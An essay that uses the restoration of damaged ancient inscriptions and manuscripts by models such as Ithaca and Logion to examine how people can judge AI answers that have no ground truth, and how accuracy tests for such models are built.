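# Overseeing AI answers that can never be checked: lessons from the restoration of damaged texts

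## What it means for an answer to be beyond checking

Scholars who edit ancient texts often have to propose words for passages that no longer exist. When part of a stone has broken off or part of a page has rotted, the editor fills the gap with whatever the surviving words make most likely. Since 2019, AI models have made such proposals too. In most cases nobody will ever compare the proposal with the original, so editing damaged texts is a good way to study how people should supervise an AI system whose answers they cannot check.

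A decree from Erythrae, a Greek city in Asia Minor, is a small example. Perhaps in the 350s BC, the city's council voted honours to Mausolus, who governed neighbouring Caria for the Persian king. The first lines named the officials who proposed the motion, but the word for them is damaged. The classicist Ulrich von Wilamowitz-Moellendorff suggested "generals" but noted that "prytaneis", a board of magistrates, was also possible. Both words have nine letters in Greek, so the size of the gap does not show which is right, and other decrees of Erythrae name both boards as proposers. Rhodes and Osborne, in *Greek Historical Inscriptions, 404–323 BC*, translate the word as "generals/prytaneis (?)" and see no grounds for deciding.

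The men who drafted the motion are dead, so they can't tell us which reading is right. The council ordered only one stele (an upright inscribed slab), for the sanctuary of Athena. Its main part is now lost, and even if it were found, the damaged letters would still be damaged. The best living epigraphers would be no better placed to decide than Rhodes and Osborne. The only real hope is finding a missing piece of the stone, which is possible, since a fragment from the top left-hand corner was found separately. Without such a find, the question has a true answer that nobody will ever know.

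### Four degrees of checkability

Most answers are easier to check than that. Some can be checked now, even though they are very hard to find. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained the refutation in a Computational Complexity blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside a minor factor, the new algorithm takes 2 to a power of order *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps, and that power eventually drops below *cn* however small *c* is. The proof came with a version in Lean,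 a language in which a computer can verify each step. Fortnow had not gone through the proof himself but still thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false.

Running the algorithm would have settled nothing because, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, even the faster of its two versions is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The result can therefore be checked only through its proof. As part of that check, a person still had to read the formal statement and confirm that it expressed the intended result. Szeider did this and found the statement correct, for a somewhat weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

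Other answers can be checked, but only with a great deal of work. Anybody could test an AI summary of a hundred thousand pages of company records by reading all the pages. Similarly, a reader could compare a printed edition of an old book with its manuscript letter by letter, but hardly anyone has the time. Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Logion*, trained a language model on premodern Greek and used it to look for mistakes in the works of Michael Psellus, an eleventh-century Byzantine author. In one edition the model picked out a word in the phrase ἤ δὲ γάρ, which gives the clumsy sense "and for indeed, sun after clouds". The researchers went to the manuscript and found ἡδύ, "sweet", where the modern editor had read ἤ δέ, so the passage says that sun after clouds is sweet. They needed the manuscript to settle the reading, because the model had ranked ἡδύ third among its suggestions,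 with a probability of 0.05 per cent.

A forecast of next year's inflation can be checked only later. The same is true of a restored inscription if the missing piece of stone is still in the ground, although nobody can know in advance whether it is. People usually have to act on such answers before they can check them.

Some answers can never be checked. Readings of lost texts are the clearest case, but many uncheckable answers have nothing to do with damage. Mausolus and Artemisia, his sister and wife, once made the whole community of Knossos in Crete their *proxenos*, a title that Greek states normally gave to an individual who looked after their interests in his own city. The wording of the decree is undisputed, but Rhodes and Osborne leave open whether the couple acted from ignorance or deliberately stretched the concept. A chatbot asked for the reason will give one, but no surviving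 document could confirm it. Claims about what would have happened otherwise can't be checked either. If a patient died on one drug, an AI system may estimate that another drug would have saved her. A trial can compare the two drugs' average effects across many patients, but nobody can go back and give this patient the other drug.

These answers lack ground truth, meaning a known correct answer against which somebody can score a proposal, but there may still be evidence for them. Rhodes and Osborne print long restorations of an Athenian decree of 352 BC about a disputed tract of sacred land because they consider the general sense secure, but they warn that some of the restorations are questionable in detail. An editor can therefore be confident of the general meaning of a lost sentence while being unsure of its words. Treating every uncheckable answer as a random guess would be a mistake,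 though forgetting that it was never checked would be a worse one.

### Gaps and errors

Epigraphy is the study of inscriptions, which are texts written directly on durable materials such as stone, pottery or metal. An inscription normally carries the original wording, so the epigrapher's main problem is physical damage. A gap where writing has been lost is called a lacuna, and an editor's or a model's proposal for the lost text is called a restoration.

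Textual criticism is the reconstruction of texts from faulty copies. Most ancient literature survives only in copies of copies. Cowen-Breen and colleagues give the example of the *Iliad*, which dates to the eighth century BC, while its earliest surviving papyrus scraps date to the third century BC and its first complete manuscripts to the tenth century AD. In between, scribes left words out, modernised spellings, replaced hard expressions with easy ones and confused words that looked or sounded alike. The transmitted text is what the surviving manuscripts read, right or wrong. Critics call it corrupt where they think it has gone wrong, and they call a proposed correction an emendation. Restorations and emendations are both conjectures, meaning that somebody reached them by reasoning rather than by reading them on the stone or in a manuscript.

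The difference between a lacuna and a corruption matters a great deal for supervising a machine. Everyone can see that a lacuna is missing something. Somebody has to suspect a corruption first, and the suspicion may be wrong, because the odd word may be what the author wrote. Emending it would then remove a true word, whereas a bad restoration puts a false word where there was none.

### How a restoration model produces its list

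*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ithaca, a neural network for Greek inscriptions that the AI company DeepMind developed with historians. The paper's collection of 78,608 inscriptions is small by the standards of language models. A later talk, *Predicting the past with deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2024), compared the ancient material to a book 40 centimetres thick and a modern training set to one 60 kilometres thick.

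The method starts by masking, or hiding, text that survives. During training, a program blanks out random stretches of each inscription, up to half of it, in lengths that imitate those of real gaps. One line from the talk reads "by the people of the Athenians, and let the secretary inscribe". Masking turns its αθηναίων ("of the Athenians") into -θ-να-ων and its γραμματεύς ("secretary") into γρα---τεύς, with a dash for each hidden letter.

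The network receives the damaged version as single letters and also as whole words where they survive. For each blank, it outputs a probability for every letter. The program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct letter. The penalty is small when *p* is close to 1 and very large when *p* is close to 0. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. In this way, the network learns which letters tend to appear in which contexts in Greek inscriptions.

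Ithaca still has to combine letters into words. With an alphabet of 24 letters, six blanks have about 191 million possible fillings, too many to try one by one. Ithaca therefore first fills the blank where the network's prediction has the highest confidence, runs the network again with that letter in place, and then moves on to the blank with the next highest confidence. At each step it keeps only the 100 most promising partial fillings. The historian sees the 20 most probable results in order, each with its probability.

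*Predicting the past with Ithaca* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) uses the heading of an Athenian decree of 361/0 BC (IG II² 116) as its worked example. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Alliance with Thessalian federation, 361/0 BC* translates the heading as "Alliance of the Athenians and Thessalians for all time". With six letters of the first word blank, Ithaca ranked συμμαχία, "alliance", first among its 20 suggestions. Lower down were ἐκκλησία, "assembly", and προξενία, the status of a *proxenos*. All three words have eight letters and end in -ία, so they fit the space equally well, and all three are common in Athenian decrees. Only "alliance" makes sense with the words that follow. The paper also includes a map of the words that most influenced the result, in which "Athenians" and "Thessalians" stand out. A reader can confirm the choice from the decree alone, because it mentions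 the alliance several times later on.

That last kind of support is missing at Erythrae. If somebody typed the Erythrae line into the same program, it would still produce the same kind of list, with one word at the top and a percentage beside it. The percentage measures how well a filling fits the patterns of the training texts. It also depends a little on a design choice, because Ithaca's makers softened the training targets by 10 per cent, partly to give historians a smoother spread of alternatives.

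DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes a successor for Latin that can fill gaps of unknown length. The model also retrieves parallels, which are texts with similar wording, function or setting that a scholar can use as evidence. Another later model, Logion, which caught the misreading in Psellus, handles corrupted words as well as gaps. For each transmitted word, it divides the word's probability in context by that of the most probable alternative that differs by no more than a set number of letters. If the ratio is very low, Logion flags the word as probably corrupt and usually suggests a replacement.

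General chatbots have not obviously made these specialised models redundant. In *Ithaca Revisited*, Locaputo, Brunello and colleagues (2026) found that Ithaca still did substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5, even though they gave GPT-5 retrieved examples. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so Ithaca's lead may not last.

### Scalable oversight

In AI safety research, scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully evaluate unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term for the problem of training a system when its real objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. By 2018, OpenAI researchers were proposing ways to extend such supervision to tasks too hard for people to judge directly.

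Most of these methods give the judge some help, such as a second AI system that looks for faults in the first one's answer. To find out whether the help works, an experimenter has to compare how often judges reach the right answer with and without it, which requires an answer key. Most experiments therefore use questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. This design is sensible, and probably the only one that yields a clean score, but it tests the methods only on checkable answers. People will also want to use them on answers that nobody can check. Good results on checkable answers are evidence about uncheckable ones only if the two kinds of question are alike in the ways that affect how well the methods work.

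Restoration models have the same history. Assael and colleagues needed ground truth, so they hid between one and ten letters of undamaged text, and Ithaca's first suggestion was right 62 per cent of the time. They also tried Ithaca on the real gaps in IG II² 116, which is missing 378 letters. They had no original to compare with, so they treated the restorations in Rhodes and Osborne's edition as ground truth and counted 45 mistakes. Many of those restorations are surely right. Decrees repeat set formulas, and the oaths that the Athenians and the Thessalians swear in this one are almost identical, so an editor can often use one to restore the other. But each "mistake" is a place where Ithaca's conjecture differs from an editor's, and the editor may be wrong.

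## How scholars judge a proposed restoration

Editors test a proposed restoration against the surviving evidence. They usually begin with the stone, because physical evidence is the hardest to dispute, and then consider the language, other texts and history. They apply the same tests whether a scholar or a program proposed the restoration.

### Letters and spaces

A single surviving stroke can rule out a proposed word. If the foot of a vertical stroke stands where the word needs a round letter, the proposal is wrong. Strokes are less useful for identifying letters, since what remains of an alpha may look just like a delta or a lambda. In *Conventions in Editing*, the Harvard epigrapher Sterling Dow (1969) told editors to judge each damaged letter in isolation and to mark it as doubtful if its strokes alone do not identify it, however obvious the word may seem from the context. Otherwise the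 editor reads the letter to fit the expected word, then uses that reading as evidence for the word.

A restoration must also fit the space available. Athenian masons of the fifth and fourth centuries BC often cut official texts on a grid, with the letters aligned in columns as well as rows. Epigraphers call this style stoichedon, and it declined rapidly after the classical period, according to McLean (2002) in *An Introduction to Greek Epigraphy of the Hellenistic and Roman Periods*. If every line has 26 letters and only nine survive in one of them, the restoration of that line must supply exactly 17. On a stone without a grid, the editor can only estimate the number of missing letters, because an iota takes up much less room than an omega.

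Even on a grid, the letter count is a less strict test than it looks. Masons sometimes left spaces blank, and Dow allowed editors to restore a blank as well as a letter, though he wanted them to give their authority for doing so. An editor can therefore make a restoration that is one letter short fit by assuming a blank. The width of the grid may also be a guess. *The cutter of IG, II², 17*, a study of one Athenian mason's inscriptions, bases its figure of 26 letters per line for one fragmentary decree on restorations in several lines that "seem certain". If those restorations are wrong, the count used to test every other line is wrong too.

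### Language, parallels and history

A restoration that fits the space must also be grammatical and use words as the author or the genre used them. Scholars learn the rules of ancient grammar from surviving texts, which contain mistakes. In *The Application of Thought to Textual Criticism* (1921), the poet and Latinist A. E. Housman admitted that this reasoning is circular, because critics derive a rule from the manuscripts and then use it to find errors in those manuscripts. He compared them to a jury that decides, from the evidence as a whole, that one of the witnesses is lying.

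Housman advised scholars to weigh examples rather than count them. In many places in Greek manuscripts, one form of the infinitive, the aorist, seems to have a future meaning. Nearly all of these places involve verbs such as "receive", whose aorist and future infinitives, δέξασθαι and δέξεσθαι, differ by one letter. It never happens with "take", whose infinitives, λαβεῖν and λήψεσθαι, look nothing alike. Greek authors had no reason to treat the two verbs differently, but copyists could easily misread one pair and not the other, so the many examples are evidence of a common copying error and not of a rule. Housman wrote that a single λαβεῖν with a future sense would weigh more than a hundred cases of δέξασθαι. Language models learn from frequency, so they could learn an error that many copyists made as good Greek.

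Parallels need the same care. McLean quotes the French epigrapher Louis Robert, who held that an inscription can be only partly understood on its own and has to be read within a series. The best parallels come from the same kind of document, in the same region and period. Harris (2016), in *The Nature of Self-Defense in Draco's Homicide Law*, insists that an editor who draws a parallel from literature should ask whether the passage is reliable and whether it concerns the same subject as the inscription. The restored text also has to fit what historians know. It can't name an official whose post did not yet exist, or a law that the courts of the time plainly did not follow.

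A proposal can pass all of these tests and still be no better than its rival, as happened with "generals" and "prytaneis" at Erythrae.

### How long a gap can an editor fill?

In 1951 Dow set a strict limit on restoring verse inscriptions, in a passage reprinted in *Lacunae in Verse Inscriptions* (2015), a post on the classics blog Laudator Temporis Acti. He thought that editors could reach some certainty if a gap was short and measurable and parts of the missing words survived. But if a whole word is missing, other than an obvious preposition or conjunction, the restorer has to know the language, the period and the poet's mind well enough to compose the same verse the poet did. Dow doubted that anybody could do this and called such restoration "a mere game". He conceded that it had some value, because it illustrates what the poet might have written and proves that the editor's readings and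 measurements are possible.

Harris points out that many types of inscription repeat set formulas. In a prose document, an editor can therefore restore a broken formula from a complete one elsewhere. This doesn't require insight into the writer's genius, because the secretary who drafted the decree was also following a pattern.

The fragmentary decree with the 26-letter lines shows the limits of that reply. One line has the beginning of the phrase "these served as envoys". *The cutter of IG, II², 17* compares decrees for Chios and Byzantium, where the name of the people who sent the envoys comes next, in the genitive case. The editor therefore knows what sort of word is missing and its case, but not which people it named. The same edition proposes a formula of praise for "the people of" and leaves the name blank. Formulas can supply words that a historian could have guessed anyway, but not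 the name, which the historian most wants.

### A clause in Draco's law

In 409/8 BC the Athenians ordered officials to inscribe Draco's law on homicide on a stone slab in front of the Royal Stoa, according to Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree to republish Draco's law on homicide*. The stone survives (IG I³ 104), but most of the law on it is badly damaged. In 1867 the epigrapher Ulrich Köhler proposed that line 33 contained a phrase known from Athenian literature, ἄρχων χειρῶν ἀδίκων, "starting unjust blows". If he was right, the law had a self-defence clause about killing a man who had struck first.

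Harris notes in his history of the dispute that Köhler gave no argument for the restoration. In 1898 Drerup traced the phrase to a model speech ascribed to the orator Antiphon, in which a man on trial for homicide says that his victim started the fight. Drerup objected that the speaker only blames the dead man for his own death and never claims a legal right to kill. Ronald Stroud nevertheless kept the phrase in his 1968 edition and reported new letters that supported it. Ten years later, Michael Gagarin based an account of self-defence in Athenian law partly on Stroud's text.

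The letters were much less clear than Stroud had thought. Robert Pitt re-examined the stone in November 2016 and studied photographs that combine light from many angles. The text is on a grid with fifty letters to the line, so the word for "blows", ΧΕΡΟΝ in the old Athenian spelling, should fill the last three spaces of line 33 and the first two of line 34. Pitt confirmed the chi and the epsilon and saw most of a round letter that would suit the omicron. Where the rho and the nu should be, he found only the foot of an upright stroke, which would suit several letters. The word for "starting" was in a worse state, as Stroud himself had read only its final alpha.

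"Unjust" is easier to make out, at the far end of line 34, but its form doesn't show whether it describes "blows". The old spelling used one letter for short and long *o*, so ΑΔΙΚΟΝ could go with "blows" or with a singular noun. The letter count was little help either, because Stroud restored "unjust blows" at both ends of line 34 and left thirty spaces between them unfilled, and almost anything could fit in a gap of that size.

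Harris then checked the other passages that use the phrase. In one speech, a naval commander sent to recover ship's equipment from a man called Theophemus comes to blows with him. The two men sue each other for assault, and the commander explains that assault means "starting unjust blows". In another speech, Demosthenes quotes the phrase from the law on assault and makes clear that he does not mean the homicide laws. Isocrates, Lysias and Aristotle also use it when discussing who hit first in a brawl. Only Antiphon's model speech is set in a homicide trial, and Harris argues that the defendant there is stretching the assault law to excuse a killing. Köhler's phrase was genuine legal Greek of roughly the right period, but it came from the law on assault.

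Harris also makes a historical argument. Demosthenes mentions that a man called Euaeon killed Boeotus after Boeotus had struck him, and that the judges were divided. Harris says that if the homicide law had excused anyone whose victim struck first, the judges should have acquitted Euaeon unanimously. This argument is weaker, since judges often disagree about how a clear law applies to a messy fight.

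The neighbouring lines also give Köhler's idea some support. Lines 37–38, which Gagarin cites from a quotation in Demosthenes, concern a man who kills on the spot while defending himself, so a related clause could fit just before them. Harris replies that those lines cover only the seizure of property. He has removed most of the evidence for the restoration but has not shown what the lost words were, so an editor now has better reason to leave the gap than to fill it.

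### When the text survives but looks wrong

An emendation has to pass one more test, because it replaces words that somebody copied. Willis (1994), in *The Science of Blunders*, separates intrinsic probability (would the author have written this?) from transcriptional probability (could a copyist have turned it into what the manuscripts have?). He invents a melodrama that survives in three copies, in which the villain lashes his "horse" in one, his "beast" in another and his "breast" in the third. "Horse" makes sense, but nobody would misread it as "breast". "Beast" explains both other readings. An inattentive copyist wrote "breast", and a more alert one noticed the nonsense and changed it to "horse".

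Willis's real example comes from *Northanger Abbey*, where a carriage carrying three people "conveyed the two from the Abbey". Somebody corrected "two" to "three" in a copy that belonged to Jane Austen's sister. This correction fixes the meaning, but few people would misread "three" as "two". Willis prefers "trio", which looks more like "two" and which Austen uses for three people in *Mansfield Park*.

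Because copyists tended to simplify, the harder of two readings is often the original. Willis adds that "harder" must mean harder for the copyist, not for a modern scholar. The rule also doesn't justify accepting a reading that makes no sense. "Breast" is the hardest of Willis's three readings, but no author would have written it. Barbara Graziosi notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Greek Philology* (Battezzato, Graziosi and Haubold, 2025) that M. L. West distinguished a more difficult reading from a more unlikely one in his 1973 handbook.

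This rule is awkward for Logion, the model that flags improbable words in Greek texts. In *Machine Learning and the Text of Aristotle*, Kotwick and Haubold (2025) acknowledge that it replaces less likely readings with more likely ones, which is what critics warn against. Logion's small spelling changes are suspect too, since Housman mocked people who alter a letter or two and see what happens. He sided with the German critic Moriz Haupt, who started with the meaning of the passage and considered the letters afterwards. Haupt said that if the sense required it, he would write *Constantinopolitanus* where the manuscripts had only *o*.

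Graziosi nevertheless thinks Housman's account of the critic's work allows a role for a machine. As she reads him, finding a conjecture takes intuition, and justifying it is a separate stage that takes careful scrutiny. The Latinist R. G. M. Nisbet said that his best conjectures came to him half asleep in an armchair after Christmas, and nobody judged them worse for it. If a conjecture's origin doesn't affect its truth, a program may propose one, as long as someone else can justify it.

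### "At home" or "alas"

Graziosi did this for a poem ascribed to Michael Psellus. The speaker, also called Michael, wishes scabies on an old count who once beat him with a stick in the Church of the Apostles, where he was hoping to watch the emperor's procession. The crowd blocked his escape, and when he finally got away he was half dead, "wailing at home and almost fainting". Logion flagged οἴκοι ("at home") and suggested οἴμοι ("alas"). Graziosi and her colleagues at first assumed that a modern editor or typist had made a mistake, but the manuscripts do have οἴκοι, so she had to argue that the manuscripts are wrong.

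She began with the meaning of the passage. Michael is still in the church, so he can't be wailing at home. "Alas" also suits the style, because the verb for "wailing" sounds tragic and the poem openly parodies tragedy, reworking the opening of Euripides' *Orestes*. She found a parallel in Constantine Stilbes, who wrote "alas, how I shall wail" about a fire that ravaged Constantinople in 1197.

Graziosi then explained the error. One manuscript writes the letters mu and kappa almost identically, and οἴμοι was no longer an everyday word, so a copyist could easily have replaced it with something more familiar. Line 56 of the same poem supports this explanation, because an eleventh-century manuscript has οἴμοι there and a fourteenth-century one has the more common φεῦ μοι, "woe is me". Graziosi also suggested that the copyist felt sorry for Michael and hurried him home, though nobody can test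 this.

Logion could not supply any of these reasons. As Graziosi says, Stilbes's line may have influenced its suggestion, but nobody can tell. If it did, an editor should avoid counting the line twice, once as a parallel and again as part of the evidence from Logion's suggestion. "Alas" still seems the better reading, mainly because it suits both the scene and the style, although a defender of οἴκοι might reply that later Greek often blurs the difference between being in a place and going to it, so that Michael simply went off home, wailing.

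### A good flag with a bad correction

A passage in Aristotle's *Metaphysics* shows that finding an error and correcting it are different skills. Aristotle mocks Hesiod and other mythologists for saying that beings who never tasted nectar and ambrosia became mortal. In the manuscripts, he then says their account of the consumption "of these causes" is beyond us. Scholars had taken the idea of eating causes as a joke. Logion flagged αἰτίων ("causes") and proposed σιτίων ("foods"), which differs by one letter.

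Kotwick and Haubold think the flag is right but the correction is wrong. In the next sentence Aristotle asks whether the gods taste "them" for pleasure, and his argument works only if "them" means food. He then argues that if the gods take nectar and ambrosia for pleasure, these are not causes of the gods' existence, so calling them causes beforehand would muddle his point.

Kotwick and Haubold turned for outside evidence to Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote a commentary around AD 200 using a copy much older than any surviving manuscript. Alexander's paraphrase follows the sentence almost piece by piece but has only "the consumption itself of these", without "causes", so they delete the word. They suggest that a reader copied it into the margin from Alexander's next sentence, which does call nectar and ambrosia causes of the gods' immortality, and that a later scribe mistook the note for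 part of the text. But that sentence also weakens their case, because Alexander might have used the word there after reading it in Aristotle. Logion could not have suggested the deletion, because they had set it to suggest only replacements that differed by one letter.

### Why proof is rare

Sometimes a conjecture matches a source that its proposer did not know. In a list in the *Poetics*, the Greek manuscripts introduce one item with a singular article where similar items have a plural. The nineteenth-century editor Leonhard von Spengel proposed the plural, and so did Logion. Neither proposal drew on a Syriac translation that probably goes back to a Greek text with the plural. This is better support than a parallel, because it suggests that the conjectured word once stood in a real manuscript. But an early copyist could have changed Aristotle's singular to a plural to make the list consistent.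 The match also doesn't show how often Logion is right, since Kotwick and Haubold chose their examples from hundreds of flags, many of them worthless.

The tests work best for excluding proposals. A clear stroke or a secure letter count that conflicts with a proposal is enough to rule it out, while usage, parallels and the likely cause of an error mostly help to rank the proposals that remain. Housman thought that only the author's own manuscript could decisively prove a reading.

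Without it, even a reading that nobody doubts may be wrong. In a fragment of the Greek poet Archilochus, long known from a quotation in a later author, the speaker asks Apollo to "point out" the guilty (*semaine*). The word is good Greek and makes sense. Then a papyrus was found that has *pemaine*, "afflict", instead, which Willis thinks better suits such a vindictive poet. He says nobody could have had any reason to suspect *semaine* before the papyrus appeared.

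## Building a test when the true text is lost

Arguments like these settle one reading at a time. They don't show how often a model is right, which a historian needs to know before relying on its next suggestion. Measuring that requires scoring many suggestions against an answer key, which doesn't exist for lost text. Researchers have used several substitutes for the key, and a good score means something different on each.

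### Hiding text that survives

The usual substitute is to hide part of a surviving text and test guesses against it. Ithaca's 62 per cent is the share of exact matches for hidden runs of one to ten letters, in 7,811 inscriptions that Assael and colleagues had kept out of its training. They also measured the character error rate, the number of single-letter edits needed to turn a guess into the right text, divided by the length of that text. A guess with two wrong letters in a gap of eight scores 25 per cent, and Ithaca averaged 26 per cent. A guess with the right noun but the wrong case ending fails as an exact match but adds only one or two edits to the error rate calculation.

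Cowen-Breen and colleagues think artificial gaps are fairly realistic because real gaps are in effect random portions of text. Damage to stones is less random. Stones often break at the edges, and decrees have their headings and dates at the top. Some gaps are deliberate. In 200 BC the Athenians, at war with Philip V of Macedon, voted to erase him and his ancestors from their monuments, so most of the resulting gaps once held names.

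Gaps of up to ten characters make up 83 per cent of those in Ithaca's collection, so the test seems to cover most of the problem. But the collection keeps editors' restorations as ordinary text, which means that the gaps it counts are the ones editors left open, presumably because many were too hard to fill. Hiding ten letters of a legible formula imitates the length of such a gap but not its difficulty. (Some of the hidden "originals" may also be restorations.)

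Masking can give the model clues that an editor would not have. Greek inscriptions usually run words together, so an editor who measures a gap of nine letters can't tell whether it held one word or two. Cullhed (2024), in *Instruction-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Text Restoration of Ancient Greek Papyri*, points out that Ithaca counts spaces as characters. A masking test therefore always gives Ithaca the right number of missing characters, spaces included, whereas an editor has to guess how many spaces to add. Cowen-Breen and colleagues hid only whole words when they tested Logion on gaps, although they note that real gaps cut across words.

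Names and numbers are a bigger problem because formulas can't supply them. Ithaca's headline scores combine them with everything else. The model recognises as whole words only the 35,884 that occur more than ten times in its collection, so it treats a rarer name as a string of letters. Cullhed's scoring ignored numerals. The writer Jason Colavito tried Ithaca's Latin successor, Aeneas, on a complete first-century inscription from Germany after removing about a third of the text. He told The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* that the model got the style and approximate date right and filled in common words correctly, but was "not even close" on names and numbers. One informal trial proves little, but it suggests that researchers should report separate scores for formulas, names and numbers, because a model with an excellent average could still be useless for the words a historian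 is looking for.

### Agreeing with the editors

The trial on IG II² 116, the Athenian alliance with the Thessalians, at least used real gaps. Ithaca differed from Rhodes and Osborne's edition in 45 places, while Pythia, an earlier model from 2019, differed in 74. Wherever Ithaca's first choice differed from the edition, its top 20 suggestions still included the editors' reading. On hidden text, the top 20 included the right answer only 78 per cent of the time.

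If Ithaca scores higher on real damage than on artificial damage, that is probably because editors restore a passage only when they think they can predict its wording, and Ithaca is good at predictable wording, rather than because it handles real damage better. Ithaca may also have learned some of the wording from editors, since its training texts included their restorations.

The trial is still reasonable evidence that Ithaca improved on Pythia, since it is hard to believe that the editors were wrong in all the extra places where Pythia's restorations differed from theirs. But the same test could never show that a model had become better than the editors at restoring texts, because it counts every improvement on their text as a mistake.

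### Agreeing with historians who changed their minds

Assael and colleagues also tested Ithaca on a question where expert opinion had recently shifted. Athenian masons at first cut the letter sigma with three strokes and later with four. Epigraphers turned this into a dating rule, under which no Athenian public document with a three-stroke sigma could be later than 446/5 BC. The rule gave early dates to a group of decrees about Athens' control of its allies, which fitted badly with what writers of the time reported about Athenian policy. A few historians objected. In 1990, researchers used photographic enhancement and laser scanning to examine a decree with three-stroke sigmas that concerned the Sicilian city of Egesta, and confirmed that it dated from 418 BC, not 458. Over the next decade, scholars moved other decrees to later dates too.

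Assael and colleagues removed the disputed decrees from Ithaca's training data and had the model date them. Ithaca works from the wording alone, so the shape of the sigmas could not affect its estimates directly. The estimates averaged 421 BC and differed from the revised dates by an average of five years, compared with 27 years for the traditional dates in the database.

| Decree | Traditional date | Revised date | Ithaca's estimate |
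|---|---|---|---|
| Oath of allegiance sworn by Chalcis | 446/5 BC | 424/3 BC | 420 BC |
| Kleinias' decree on collecting tribute | 448/7 BC | 425/4 BC | 424 BC |

This is better evidence than agreement with an edition, because the database gave these decrees their traditional dates and Ithaca did not repeat them. But the scans are direct evidence only for the Egesta decree. For the others, Ithaca's dates can only be checked against current opinion, which could change again.

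Removing the decrees from training may also have biased Ithaca toward later dates, because they include many of the best-known candidates for early imperial decrees. If most of the similar texts left in the collection date from the 420s or later, Ithaca would have dated the disputed ones to the same period whether or not they belonged there. None of its estimates was earlier than 433 BC. Researchers could check for this bias by also removing some Athenian texts that other evidence places firmly in the 450s and seeing whether Ithaca dates them to the 420s as well.

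### Newly published texts

With large language models, another worry is that the training data may already include the test texts. Cullhed adapted Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta, to restore Greek texts. Pages from the standard databases of inscriptions and papyri sometimes appear in the web archives used to train such models. Cullhed therefore added to the test six recently edited inscriptions that had not been openly available online in December 2023 and two unpublished papyri in Uppsala.

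Both models did worse on the new inscriptions. The best version of Cullhed's model ranked the right answer first 62 per cent of the time on older inscriptions and 51 per cent on the new ones. Ithaca fell from 61 to 47 per cent. Since Ithaca was not built on a general web-trained model, Cullhed infers that the new texts are harder, and that Llama's earlier score did not depend on the answers being in its training data.

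That seems right, but it doesn't explain why they are harder. The older test inscriptions come from the same database as the training texts, so many of them probably have close relatives there. The new ones are also an odd group. Cullhed hid 4,111 passages, but all came from six inscriptions, and two of those are in verse, which Dow thought nobody could restore with any certainty. Results for the papyri varied even more, with 62.5 per cent right on one and 37.2 per cent on the other. A historian with a new text should probably expect a lower score than the published average, but can't say how much lower. Even this test hid letters that survive, so it doesn't directly measure accuracy on the real gaps in the same texts.

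### When a missing piece turns up

Occasionally somebody finds part of the lost text. Alexander the Great destroyed Thebes in 335 BC, and about twenty years later the Macedonian ruler Cassander refounded it with help from other Greeks. Scholars have known part of an inscribed list of the donors since the nineteenth century. A rescue excavation uncovered a second fragment, which Kostas Buraselis published in 2014. According to the Museum of Cycladic Art's *List of donors for the rebuilding of Thebes*, this fragment shows that many Macedonians and Cypriots contributed. Attalus' *Contributions for the Restoration of Thebes* adds that the gifts came in various currencies.

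Buraselis thought that the two fragments did not join, but the museum in Thebes later fitted them together. Kalliontzis and Papazarkadas (2019), in *The Contributions to the Refoundation of Thebes*, then edited the whole text from the stone, corrected some earlier assumptions and proposed new restorations. They were writing an edition and a history, not evaluating earlier restorations. A new fragment proves an old restoration right or wrong only where it preserves the letters that someone had guessed. Elsewhere it adds new information, and its broken edges give editors more gaps to fill.

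Some finds test restorations indirectly. Scholars have added two pieces to an Athenian decree of 393 BC for Euagoras, king of Salamis in Cyprus. Neither piece joins the other or the fragment already known, but *Athens Honors King Euagoras of Salamis* explains that one of them helps to establish the number of letters in a line. Once that number is secure, it can rule out restorations that nobody had reason to doubt, even in lines that the new piece does not preserve any part of.

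Finds also show which missing words editors could have guessed. Schweigert published a new fragment of an Athenian inventory that records two golden statues of Nike, the goddess of victory. One weighed exactly two talents, close to that of the other golden Nikai on record, so an editor could have made a good guess at the weight. A sculptor called Deinokrates made the other. Schweigert could not find him mentioned anywhere else, so no parallel would have suggested his name.

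It would be useful to know what proportion of old conjectures later finds have confirmed. Counting only the famous cases would make the proportion look too high, because scholars remember brilliant guesses and forget most of the bad ones. A fair count would have to include every conjecture made about a passage before the new evidence appeared. For texts that survive in copies, the new evidence may also be wrong, since a papyrus is itself a copy. A fair count is easier with models, because a researcher could run a model trained before a find on the old text and compare all its suggestions with the new fragment.

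### A thousand suspicious words in Psellus

Errors in surviving text are harder to test than gaps, because the researcher first has to establish which words are wrong. In their first tests of Logion, Cowen-Breen and colleagues made the errors themselves. They changed one letter at random in each paragraph of Psellus, choosing changes that produced another word he used at least ten times, so that a dictionary check would not catch them. The paragraphs averaged 230 words, and Logion ranked the altered word as the most suspicious in 90.5 per cent of 615 trials.

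A random change usually makes nonsense of a sentence, while copyists' errors that lasted for centuries often make sense, which is why readers missed them. Brooks, Haubold and colleagues (2024) therefore collected real errors in *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek*. They used Logion's ratio to score Psellus's works, about a million words. A philologist who knew the text well then spent more than 100 hours on the 1,000 most suspicious words from two-fifths of it.

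The confirmed errors were of three kinds. The expert found 42 digitisation errors by comparing the digital text with the printed edition, and 114 print errors by comparing the edition with the manuscripts. The expert identified another 61 errors as scribal by reasoning alone, because in these places the manuscripts themselves seemed to be wrong. Brooks and colleagues call the scribal labels preliminary.

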